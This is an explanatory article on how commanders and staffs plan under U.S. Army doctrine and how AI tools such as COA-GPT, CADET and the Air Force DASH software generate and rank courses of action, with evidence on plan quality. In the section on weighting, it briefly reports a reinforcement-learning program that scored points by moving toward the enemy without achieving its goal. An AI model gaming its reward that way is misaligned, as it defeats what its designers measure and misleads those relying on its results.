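# How human judgement and AI-generated options combine in military planning and decisions

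## How does a military staff plan, and where do machine-generated options come in?

In military planning, a commander and a staff turn a mission into orders that units can carry out. The staff is the group of officers who analyse, draft and coordinate for the commander. They work out several possible ways to accomplish the mission, and the commander chooses one, alters one or sends them all back. An option is called a course of action once the staff has developed it enough to compare it with others.

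Armed forces now use artificial intelligence in planning, increasingly in the form of language models, which are AI systems trained on text that produce text, including plans, in response to instructions. A machine-generated option is a course of action, or part of one, that software proposes. Such software is a type of decision-support system, which informs or advises a person who keeps the authority to decide. How well the person and the software perform together depends a good deal on which part of planning the software takes over. The U.S. Army publishes its planning method in unusual detail, and much of the experimentation with AI has used that method.

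### A garrison to relieve

Suppose an enemy has cut the sea route to an island where a friendly garrison holds the only airfield. The garrison has food and ammunition for ten days. A higher headquarters orders a relief force to reach the island, and the force must sail in three days.

Its staff works out three courses of action. In course A, fast ships with a light escort run straight for the main harbour and land on day five, which risks ships to save time. In course B, minesweepers, escorts and aircraft clear the way for the transports, which arrive on day nine, with one day's margin for the garrison. In course C, the force lands in phases, beginning with a small group on day six, and keeps a large reserve at sea until the commander has seen how the enemy responds. This lets the commander decide later where to commit most of the strength, but it makes the first landing weak.

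### The seven steps

The U.S. Army's planning method is the military decision-making process. *ADP 5-0 The Operations Process* (2019) lists seven steps, which commanders and staffs normally take in order, returning to earlier ones as they learn more.

| Step | The work | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | The staff collects the higher order, maps and its own estimates, and divides up the time | Commander's initial guidance; first warning order |
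| 2. Mission analysis | The staff establishes what the order demands, what limits apply and what it must assume | Mission statement; first version of the commander's intent; planning guidance; second warning order |
| 3. Course of action development | The staff devises several courses of action | A written statement and a sketch of each |
| 4. Course of action analysis | The staff wargames each one, playing it move by move against the enemy's likely responses | Refined courses of action; a list of the decisions the commander will face during the operation |
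| 5. Course of action comparison | The staff weighs the courses of action against set criteria | A decision matrix; the staff's recommendation |
| 6. Course of action approval | The commander chooses, alters or rejects | The approved course of action; final intent; third warning order |
| 7. Orders production, dissemination and transition | The staff writes the order and hands it over to the units | Operation plan or order |

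A warning order gives units advance notice so they can start preparing before the plan exists. The U.S. Army's 1997 manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, has almost the same list of steps on its cover, and *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026) still treats the process as the way a division (a formation of ten thousand soldiers or more) plans. Staffs do not always carry it out well, and Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduced a handbook that the Army wrote to reverse the poor performance its observers kept seeing in exercises.

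Staffs do a good deal of arithmetic during course of action development, when they compare the two sides' strength. The planning chapter of the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), which a newer manual replaced in 2022, includes a table of historical minimum force ratios. The best-known rule of this kind is three attackers for every defender in a prepared position. Soldiers and scholars disagree about how useful such numbers are, and *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) presents both sides. The analyst Christopher Lawrence found force ratios useful across a database of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991. But a 1988 publication of the U.S. Congress warned that nobody can quantify leadership, morale or tactical competence, and that a model without them cannot predict a real conflict. The same dispute applies to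 any software that scores plans by numbers.

Staffs can lay out the wargame in three ways. They can divide the area into belts and play what happens across each, follow a single avenue of approach from start to finish, or draw a box around one critical place and play only what happens there. The relief force's staff would probably draw a box around the harbour, since courses A and B both succeed or fail there.

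The decision matrix is a table with courses of action along one side and criteria along the other. Each criterion carries a weight, and the weights can determine which course ranks first. For example, doubling the weight on speed rather than on expected losses will tend to favor a faster course over one with lower expected losses. Weighting is also easy to get wrong. The Army's 2014 manual contained errors in its instructions for weighting, which the Army corrected in April 2016.

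### Five tests

A course of action has to pass five tests before the staff spends time wargaming it.

A course of action must be feasible, meaning that the force can carry it out with the time, space and resources available. Course B fails this test if the minesweepers need two days longer than the staff thought. It must also be acceptable, so the likely gain has to justify the losses and risk. Course A fails this test if the commander cannot do without the fast transports. Finally, it must be suitable, which means that it accomplishes the mission and stays within the commander's intent and guidance. A raid on the enemy's ports would fail this test if it left the garrison starving, even if the raid itself went well.

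A course of action must also be distinguishable, meaning that it differs in substance from the other candidates. Delaying the sailing by six hours, for example, does not create a new course of action. And each course must be complete, covering the whole mission from first move to end state and giving every major unit a role. A landing plan that makes no arrangements for unloading the ships is incomplete.

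Staff can largely check whether a course of action is feasible and complete, and software can help. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much loss a particular commander will accept for a particular gain. Options must also be distinguishable, which matters for machine generation because a program can produce two hundred variants of the same course of action and leave the commander with only one choice.

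### Time

A headquarters that plans until the last hour leaves its units no time to prepare. The Army's one-third/two-thirds rule therefore reserves two-thirds of the planning time for subordinate units, as three officers of a 101st Airborne Division brigade explain in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The relief force has 72 hours before it sails, so its staff gets 24 for all seven steps. Ships' captains and landing battalions get the other 48 to make their own plans, load and rehearse.

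Once an operation is under way, a staff may not have time for the seven steps. The Army has a shorter method for this, the rapid decision-making and synchronization process, in which leaders use experience and intuition to form one course of action that fits the existing order. They skip the formal criteria and the alternatives because both take too long. Software that produces options in seconds saves some of the hours a staff would spend developing them, though somebody still has to check them.

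### Intent and mission command

The commander's intent is a short statement of what will count as success. In Army doctrine it has three parts: the wider purpose of the operation, the key tasks the force must perform, and the end state, meaning the conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation is over. For the island, the purpose might be to keep the airfield out of enemy hands, the key tasks might be to open the sea route and hold the harbour, and the end state might be a resupplied garrison and a relief force still able to fight. That last condition counts against any version of course A that gets the supplies in but loses the fleet.

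Commanders who state their intent don't have to dictate every move. Under mission command, the approach set out in the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), subordinates make decisions within the commander's intent wherever the situation allows. Prussian reformers developed the idea after Napoleon beat their army at Jena, having realised that field commanders often knew more about what was happening in a battle than the general staff did. The German army wrote the practice into its drill regulations in 1888, and the American regulations of 1905 contained a similar rule: "An order should not trespass on the province of the subordinate."

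Intent alone is not enough, however. The U.S. Army's *Planning* describes a British tank commander, apparently in an exercise, whose order stated only his intent. His two tank companies attacked hard and within that intent, but on a wide front and without supporting each other. The enemy destroyed them piecemeal, and then the infantry behind them. An order therefore needs enough detail to keep units working together, but not so much that they lose their freedom to act. Software lets a staff add detail with very little effort, which would have helped the tank commander but also makes it easier to fill an order with decisions that subordinates should make.

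### Who does what

The Army divides planning into a conceptual part and a detailed part. The commander personally leads conceptual planning, which means understanding the situation, defining the problem, setting the end state and sketching the operation in broad terms. The staff does the detailed planning, which includes movement tables, fuel consumption, target lists and weapon effects. According to the brigade officers at the Modern War Institute, the commander frames the problem, selects the decisive operation and accepts risk, while the staff keeps its estimates up to date, compares options and turns guidance into orders.

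Framing the problem is the least visible of the commander's tasks and may well be the most consequential. Courses A, B and C all rest on the assumption that the problem is how to get supplies and troops in. A commander who saw the problem as getting the garrison out, or as breaking the enemy's blockade for good, would want quite different plans. A staff or a language model asked for ways to relieve the island will tend to propose landings. When a problem is hard to define, commanders use a separate Army method, the Army design methodology, to examine what the problem is before they begin the seven steps.

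In practice the two parts of planning overlap. The Army gives the example of a deployment schedule, a detail that can force a change in the whole approach. If the staff finds that the minesweepers cannot leave port until day four, course B is no longer possible, and a logistics officer's calculation has narrowed the commander's choice. A program that did the calculation would narrow the choice in the same way, even if nobody had delegated a decision to it.

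### Tactical and operational levels

The tactical level is where units fight for particular objectives, such as the harbour on the island. The strategic level sets the aims of the war. The operational level lies between them and links battles to the aims of a campaign. While a tactical commander concentrates on a specific task, an operational commander has to coordinate several lines of effort, according to *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026). Reinforcing one may bring a local success but cause another to run out of strength too early. For the relief force, the tactical question is how to take and hold the harbour. The operational questions are whether the escorts that course B requires can leave the strait they are guarding, and what allies and civilian agencies will do in the meantime.

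At this level the armed services usually plan together, under joint doctrine. The steps are nearly the same, running from planning initiation through mission analysis and work on courses of action to a plan or order. NDU Press (2017) notes that planners follow them for long campaigns, contingencies and sudden crises alike. The people and the timescale differ. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes the usual working group, the operational planning team, as a temporary body of officers from operations, intelligence, logistics, communications and other fields who work on one planning problem. Their work can last far longer than the day or two a brigade spends planning. One joint war plan, OPLAN 1003, took 16 months to update and execute, and the U.S. Army's *All According to Plan* attributes much of the delay to the work of moving information from planning files into tactical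 systems. Success with a short tactical problem is therefore weak evidence about campaign planning, where the plan has more parts and the results take longer to appear.

### Four jobs for software

Software can draft text, generate options, rank them or criticise a plan. A single language model can do all four, depending on what an officer asks of it, but each task affects the commander's decision differently.

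In drafting, the software puts what people have already decided into the required format. The brigade officers, for instance, used a tool to turn a plans officer's spoken explanation into a first draft of an order. Mistakes in a draft can be dangerous, since a wrong boundary line can lead units to fire on each other, but the idea behind the plan is still the officer's. In criticism, the software produces objections or awkward questions, and the staff still decides the plan and has to find the answers. This is most useful around the wargame, where one question might be what happens to course A if the enemy mines the harbour after the ships have sailed.

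Ranking comes much closer to the decision. A recommendation is the option that the software marks as the best, or the only one it shows. A program that generates fifty courses of action and displays one has ranked them, even if it shows no score. People also choose what the program should measure, and they sometimes choose badly. In Vietnam the Pentagon took the count of enemy dead as a sign of progress, but Gallitelli cites a later study in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered it an effective measure.

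Practitioners disagree most about whether machines should generate options. COA-GPT, the experimental system that Gallitelli examines, proposes courses of action for a staff to consider. The brigade officers did not use their tools for that step. They developed their concepts by hand at the map because, in their view, the work depends on tactical imagination and the commander's sense of acceptable risk. They say that doctrine makes the same division, but doctrine seems less clear than that. The staff ordinarily devises courses of action, as in Chapa and Cantu's description of the planning team, while the commander guides the work beforehand and chooses afterwards. Machine-generated options therefore enter planning at a point where the commander's concept and the staff's work already overlap.

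## How does a machine produce and rank courses of action?

Since the 1990s, programs have generated courses of action by using evolutionary algorithms or by filling in the details of a human's sketch. More recently, language models have written them. Ranking methods have changed much less. Most systems still give each plan a numerical score, and somebody has to decide beforehand what earns a high score.

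### Earlier systems

*FOX-GA* (Hayes and Schlabach, 1998) described a program that searched for brigade attack plans with a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on natural selection. The user entered the state of both forces and the risk the commander would accept. The program already held a simplified map and six typical enemy plans. It coded each friendly plan as a string of 36 ones and zeros, recording, for example, which units take which route and how the brigade uses its reserve. It then spliced pairs of strings together, made small random changes, tested each new plan against all six enemy plans in a rough simulation and kept those with the best average result. It tested about 3,000 plans a minute, while a staff working by hand needs 10 to 15 minutes to wargame one plan against one enemy plan.

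The output was a list of 10 to 20 plans, from which the staff would pick three to five to develop. A genetic algorithm tends to fill such a list with near-copies of the best plan. Hayes and Schlabach therefore made theirs keep good plans that arranged the units differently, because officers regarded those as different plans. This was an early way of meeting the Army's demand that options be distinguishable. Averaging the scores across enemy plans seems a weaker feature, because a plan that does very well against five enemy plans but loses the brigade against the sixth can still score highly.

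CADET, which the Army funded from the late 1990s, worked out the details of a plan that people had outlined. According to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016), it took in the commander's sketch and written statement, which usually contained between 2 and 20 high-level tasks. In about 20 seconds on a laptop, it expanded these into as many as 500 scheduled actions, with routes, supply needs, expected losses and likely enemy reactions. It set them out in a synchronisation matrix, a chart with time across the top and functions such as manoeuvre and logistics down the side.

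Kott and colleagues then had nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, grade matrices from CADET and from human staffs without knowing which was which. To disguise the source, they added spelling mistakes to some of CADET's matrices. CADET averaged 4.2 on a ten-point scale and the staffs 4.4, a difference well within the spread of the grades. CADET scored higher than the staffs in two of the five scenarios, lower in two and tied in one, according to *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016).

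A CADET matrix took about 0.4 person-hours to produce, including light editing by a retired officer, compared with roughly 16 for a staff. The 16 is an estimate from people who had watched similar exercises, and the 0.4 leaves out the time to enter the sketch, but only a very large error could account for the difference. The judges were grading the detailed work, though, and a person had supplied the concept in every case.

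The designers of Deep Green, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, also wanted people to supply the options. AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead* describes the design just before work began, around 2007. Officers would sketch options for both sides on a screen and explain them aloud. A simulator called Blitzkrieg would then project the many ways they could play out. During the battle, a third component, Crystal Ball, would use incoming reports to update the likelihood of each future and warn the commander when a decision was due. The first goal was to analyse three options for each side in under 30 minutes, and the final goal was three minutes.

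*Beyond Chess*, an account by the USC Information Sciences Institute, one of the contractors, shows why this was hard. Chess pieces stand still between moves and both players see the whole board, while military units move continuously and commanders see only part of the battlefield. The institute also described Deep Green as generating options itself, which doesn't quite match the program manager's description, so the division of labour may still have been undecided.

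### COA-GPT, step by step

Programs like FOX-GA and CADET needed a purpose-built model of tactics. About 95 percent of the programming effort in FOX-GA went into its wargame. COA-GPT, from the Army Research Laboratory, starts from a general-purpose language model instead. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and a related model that accepts images. They put the information the models needed into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, and did not train either model for military work.

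The prompt opens with a standing instruction to act as a military commander's assistant. It includes a few sentences of doctrine listing six forms of manoeuvre (envelopment and frontal attack, for example), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. The mission and the terrain follow in ordinary prose. In the laboratory's test, the mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The terrain text named four bridges and gave their coordinates. The prompt ends with a list of every unit on both sides, giving each unit's identification number, type and position.

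The model outputs JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. Each plan has a name, an overview and one command for every friendly unit. A unit can be given only two commands: move to a point, fighting whatever it meets on the way, or go after a specific enemy unit.

The overview has to explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the Army's five tests. The rule that every unit must receive a command partly covers the fifth, completeness. But a language model can write that a plan is feasible without calculating any travel times, so a simulation or the staff has to check the plan later.

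The software then draws the plan on a map, with arrows and a short summary. A commander who dislikes something types the objection in plain words, and the model writes a new version, repeating this until the commander approves. The software then runs the plan several times in a simulator and reports the losses and the score. The first draft takes seconds, and the whole exchange takes a few minutes. An officer on the island operation might type that the escorts must refuel on day two. The model would have to change every later timing that depends on the escorts, and somebody would have to check that it had changed them all.

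### The test in StarCraft II

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a militarised version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units attacked 17 enemy units across a river. The game's built-in program controlled the defenders, which held fixed positions at three crossings while one aviation unit flew a fixed patrol. A plan earned ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed and for each that retreated over a bridge. The researchers also counted losses on both sides.

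The researchers compared COA-GPT with a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times with mouse and keyboard, and with programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. The strongest of these programs began its training from a single human demonstration. The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times, for 50 runs per version.

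COA-GPT outscored all the reinforcement learning programs on average when it worked from text alone and without feedback. The version that also received a map image scored about the same as those programs without feedback and higher than them with it. Feedback raised the average score and made results more consistent, and the best version scored 3.4 percent below the human expert. The strongest reinforcement learning program needed 112,000 simulated battles of training, while COA-GPT could handle new forces or terrain without further training.

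To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave every plan the same two corrections. The first was "Make sure both our aviation units directly engage the enemy aviation unit." The second sent the scout alone to one bridge and split the other ground units into two groups to attack the enemy's artillery. Because the second correction is a good part of a plan in itself, the improvement shows that the model could carry out a person's idea, which is useful, but it is much weaker evidence of the quality of the model's own ideas.

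COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other methods, even after feedback. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because each unit received one order at the start and followed it to the end, whereas the human and the learning programs could give new orders throughout. This difference in control makes the 3.4 percent gap hard to interpret as a measure of planning skill. The test was also unrealistic, because COA-GPT was given the position of every enemy unit, which no real staff has, and the enemy stayed still, which few real enemies do. The test is better evidence that a language model can write valid, executable orders for a small battle than that it can outplan an opponent.

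In July 2026 the laboratory took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin in California. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders at several levels of command can now direct a set of AI agents, programs that carry out parts of a task on their own, by drawing on a shared map. Amar Marathe, who manages the program, said that communicating intent clearly to machines is a major scientific hurdle when soldiers and systems are spread out. Researchers can also swap parts of the system without rebuilding it.

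The Army says the tool could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but its announcement includes no measurements of plan quality or of time saved at Fort Irwin. The 2024 test is therefore more informative. The Air Force's trials, described next, are better evidence than either for comparisons with human planners.

### Retrieval, simulation and agents

Other designers have added parts to the basic arrangement of one model and one prompt. Each part corrects a different kind of mistake.

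A language model asked for a harbour's depth or a missile's range may give a plausible but false figure. Retrieval addresses this by first looking up the relevant entries in a database that people have checked and adding them to the prompt. There is little published evidence on how much this helps with courses of action. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes some related work, including a scenario generator guided by a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between things) and MilChat, a model trained on military data to give accurate information about enemy equipment. The facts a model learns through such training are fixed at one date, whereas a staff can update a database every hour.

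A planning tool also needs a source of data. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) describes a new command system that replaces separate systems for fires, logistics and airspace with shared data. That data would be an obvious source, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that corrupt or outdated data can pass directly into decisions about the use of force. If the database still lists a minesweeper as available after it went into dock last week, the tool will retrieve it and put it in the plan.

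Simulation catches plans that read well but fail in execution. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, had a language model, human experts and a simulator each rank seven plans for an air attack on a defended command centre. The model ranked one plan fourth, but it came sixth in simulation because its route took the aircraft into the defenders' fire. The model ranked another plan sixth, but it came fourth in simulation. The human experts' ranking was closer to the simulator's, differing only in the order of the top two plans. The simulator can be wrong too, but it can add up exposure to fire along a route in a way that someone reading the plan can't.

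A weak simulated enemy can also make a plan look better than it is. In the easier of Huang and colleagues' two settings, plans written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time when a general language model ran the defence, but only 48 percent of the time against a model trained to predict where the attacking aircraft would go. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 50 synthetic scenarios. The friendly side won 92 percent of the wargames when the enemy tried one reply, and 82 percent when the enemy tried eight replies and kept the best. That study generated its plans by simple random sampling, so its percentages are not evidence about language models.

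*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes work at West Point that connected a simulator to the map software soldiers already carry. A simulated squad successfully followed a leader's planned route through a mock village at Fort Irwin. Such replays could give the leader estimates of movement times and engagement ranges, although the simulated soldiers could not enter buildings or call for artillery. Corbett also used reinforcement learning to train five versions of the software to find a plan by themselves, for between two and a half and four hours each, but none met the standard for success. He proposes to start the search from the leader's plan and improve on it, but has not yet tested this.

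Huang and colleagues split the work among four agents so that a single model does not have to do everything in one pass. The first looks for routes that avoid the defences, the second estimates the success, losses and time of each route, and the third assigns aircraft and weapons and sets the timing. The fourth checks the result against fixed rules, such as limits on ammunition, and sends violations back for repair. In a test against a less capable defence, a single model succeeded in 72 percent of runs and lost an average of 2.28 aircraft, while the four agents together succeeded in 86 percent and lost an average of 1.33.

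The researchers also removed the agents one at a time. Without the route-finder, the success rate fell to 65 percent, lower than that of the single model working alone. It fell to 73 percent without the coordinating planner and to 77 percent without the estimator, though the attack was quicker without the estimator. The gain therefore depended on the specific jobs the agents did.

*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) uses a similar chain to write operations orders, with each agent building on the previous one's output. This keeps a long document consistent, but presumably an early mistake can also be passed on to later agents. Vidra and colleagues tried a council in which five specialist agents proposed plans, other agents criticised them, and an adjudicator had the best two revised. The adjudicator chose a revised plan in 76 percent of scenarios, but the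 revisions made almost no measurable difference to how much pressure the enemy's best reply put on the plan.

It is hard to tell how far armed forces have combined these parts in the systems they use. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy makes the maturity of existing systems difficult to judge. They propose a full design for such a system, in which a language model reads the higher headquarters' order and different wargaming models serve different levels of command.

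### Ranking the island plans

Suppose the relief force's software has scored the three courses of action out of 10 on speed, low losses and the size of the reserve kept. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The last three columns give the totals when one criterion has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each.

| Course of action | Speed | Low losses | Reserve kept | Total, speed first | Total, low losses first | Total, reserve first |
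|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast run to the harbour | 9 | 4 | 3 | **6.8** | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| B: clear the way, then land | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5.8 | **7.0** | 6.2 |
| C: land in phases | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.4 | **7.2** |

When speed has the largest weight, course A's weighted sum is 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.8. The scores stay the same as the weights change, yet each course ranks first once. The ranking therefore depends on a value judgement about how much loss or how much reserve a gain in speed is worth. Better data on mines or ship speeds would improve the scores but could not supply that judgement.

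Equal weights have the same problem, because they assume that a point of speed is worth exactly a point of reserve, which a commander might well reject. They put C first with 6.7, ahead of B with 6.3 and A with 5.3. Small changes in the weights can also change the ranking. If the other two criteria share the remaining weight equally, A leads only while speed has a weight above about 0.54. A commander who sees only "A, 6.8" would not know that cutting the weight on speed from 0.6 to 0.5 makes C the recommendation.

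The scores also depend on judgement. Course A lands only a day before C's first group, and whether that justifies a three-point gap depends partly on how badly the garrison needs early help. Adding up weighted scores also lets a strength on one criterion offset a failure on another. A version of A that loses the fleet fails the commander's intent, so planners should reject it before calculating a total.

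So it matters who set the weights. FOX-GA let the user choose between two scoring rules, one based only on damage to the enemy relative to friendly losses and one that also included ground gained. More often, the developers decide. Vidra and colleagues gave effectiveness a weight of 0.5, cost 0.3 and risk 0.2 in their basic quality score. Huang and colleagues' score rises with success and falls with losses, ammunition use and deviation from the aircraft's planned paths. Under the StarCraft scoring, the net score is zero when a unit crosses a bridge and is then destroyed, or when one friendly unit is traded for one enemy unit. That may help explain how COA-GPT combined high scores with heavy losses. A commander with no replacements would give those losses more weight.

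Developers can also set weights that have unintended effects. Corbett's software received 5 points for destroying the enemy squad, plus a little for each enemy soldier killed, and 0.002 points each time it moved closer to the enemy. One version averaged 8.2 points without killing anybody. Corbett attributes the failure to the software settling too early on a mediocre route. But the only other reward in his table was for moving closer to the enemy, so the software seems to have earned most of its points that way.

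With a language model, the weights can be even harder to find. If an officer asks which course of action is best, the model may name A and give sensible reasons, but provide no table of scores and weights that anyone could adjust. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision-support systems structure the decision before the human enters it, and a ranking with hidden weights is a clear example. A staff can avoid some of this by asking for the scores and weights separately, and for the point at which the ranking would change. The commander is responsible for setting priorities and so should choose the weights, preferably before the software shows which option ranks first.

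## How good are machine-generated plans compared with human ones?

The most direct recent comparison comes from the U.S. Air Force, which ran three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025 called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each experiment, software companies and a team of military programmers spent about two weeks building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In the third, the best tool produced workable plans about twice as often as people did.

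The Air Force's Transformational Model breaks command and control into 52 separate choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Each experiment covered one small part of the model.

| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | Crews decided seven times faster with the tools | Software errors "on par" with human errors |
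| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Software took under 10 seconds | Software accuracy "on par" with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate courses of action | Software took under a minute, people about 19 minutes | 97 percent of the best tool's options viable, 48 percent of people's |

### The first two experiments

Most of the published figures come from the officers who ran the series, often through Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes DASH 1, in which American and Canadian battle managers played a combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. In the second run, the software produced three times as many valid solutions as people had alone. Practice from the first run may account for some of the gain in speed.

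In DASH 2 the battle managers had to choose the best available weapon to destroy a known target. This is hard because one strike may need a second weapon on another aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them, as Captain Steven Mohan, who took part, told DefenseScoop. The software read each order as it arrived and gave the battle manager a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons.

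The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* gives the official results. The software generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

Two officers on the project gave very different figures for how much faster the software was. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, said it was 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense calculated in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that this made the software 400 times faster per plan. The two officers were probably timing different things, but the software was much faster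 by either figure.

They also seemed to disagree about accuracy. The official line was that the software matched human performance, but General Claude told reporters that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software might, for example, pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Mohan also said that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

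Both statements can be true if people also made many mistakes, since the software could then match them and still produce many plans that would fail. Ohlund said about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, a batch of 300 solutions contains about 90 bad ones, while three human plans with the same error rate contain about one. Somebody has to find those 90, and General Claude described the errors as subtle. But the battle managers worked from ranked lists, so the quality of the top few entries matters more than the average, and neither officer gave a figure for those entries.

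### DASH 3

The third experiment came closest to what a staff does when it develops courses of action. Six companies and one military team built the tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Some of the problems were routine for an air force, such as planning an airstrike or moving aircraft whose base was damaged. Others were less familiar, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship as it drifted. The operators had an hour for the problems.

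Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute and accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes. With the best tool, 97 percent of options met the same standard.

A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Henley does not give the number of plans, but even if the best tool made only 30 and 29 were viable, the usual margin of error would put its true rate between about 83 and 99 percent, still far above 48 percent. The test conditions are a more serious problem than the sample size.

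The Air Force compared the best tool with the people's overall rate. A fairer comparison would match the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Picking the best tool after seeing the results also tends to overstate how good it is, because a top score usually reflects some luck as well as skill. If the other tools did much worse, a commander who bought one of them would get far less than 97 percent.

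The winning company had also done a lot of preparation. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said that people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The company's developers had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages so that their software could use them. The time of under a minute presumably excludes this work. In a real operation the data would keep changing, so somebody would have to keep cleaning it.

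The people worked under stress that was imposed deliberately, and outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The group also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Ohlund pointed out that the computer does not forget, whereas many of the people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing when they needed them.

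The result is still relevant because real staffs also face unfamiliar problems when they are tired and short of time, and software that can supply every missile's range would help them. But 48 percent is a poor estimate of what a trained staff with the right specialists can do in a day. The Army staffs whose grades CADET roughly matched had trained for the work and had far more time.

### What "viable" leaves out

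Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither Breaking Defense nor Henley names the judges, gives their criteria or reports that they graded without knowing which plans came from software. This matters because software output often looks tidier than a plan written in a hurry. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* describes how researchers gave CADET's output the same visual style as the staffs' work for blind grading.

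A plan can also be viable without being good. "Viable and tactically valid" sounds close to what the Army calls feasible, and perhaps partly to what it calls suitable. A commander who knows only that two plans are viable doesn't know whether their losses are acceptable or which plan is better. A tool that produced only mediocre plans could score 100 percent, while a crew that produced one brilliant plan and one useless one would score 50 percent. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the software's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on, which suggests that at least some needed more work before use.

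Neither account describes an enemy who changed tactics in response to the plans. The judges seem to have assessed the plans as written, without playing them out against an opponent. COA-GPT's test in StarCraft II had a similar weakness. The air-attack simulations by Huang and colleagues showed how much a better defence can lower a plan's success rate.

The DASH 3 simulation also could not fully include weather, so human controllers announced its effects, such as a closed airfield or a delay. This tests whether a crew can adapt to bad weather, but it is weaker evidence that the software would now avoid choosing an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, the problem in the DASH 2 example.

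### Adopting plans unchecked

A 97 percent rate means that about 3 plans in every 100 would not work. For one decision, that may be a better risk than a hurried human plan, but the chance of a failure grows over many decisions. If each plan has an independent 97 percent chance of being viable, the chance that *n* plans in a row are all viable is 0.97 to the power *n*, which is 74 percent for 10 plans and 54 percent for 20. By the 23rd plan, the headquarters has more likely than not adopted at least one that fails.

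In practice the errors would probably be correlated. A tool that ignores cloud will do well during a week of clear skies, then produce many bad plans on the first overcast day. A staff used to good plans would then face the failures all at once, possibly across several units.

The rate also covers only part of the work. Breaking Defense reports that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps that the Air Force's model requires for an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps and got each one right 97 percent of the time, and nobody caught the mistakes between steps, only about 67 percent of plans would be free of errors. Nobody has measured such a chain, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how much depends on those checks. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

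A reviewer who caught nine out of ten bad plans would cut the failure rate from 3 percent to 0.3 percent. The same reviewer would also improve the human plans, and staffs normally wargame their plans before adopting them. The 48 percent is therefore a rate for quick first attempts, which most headquarters would not send out as orders.

### Donovan at the Army War College

The evidence is less favourable at the operational level. In late May 2025, researchers at the U.S. Army War College used Donovan, a language-model system from Scale AI, in a weeklong operational wargame. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report three weaknesses. When asked for a movement time, Donovan gave a plausible answer without doing the calculation. It could not reason reliably about geography, which made its movement tables worse. It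 also had trouble recalling earlier rounds of work unless users managed its memory.

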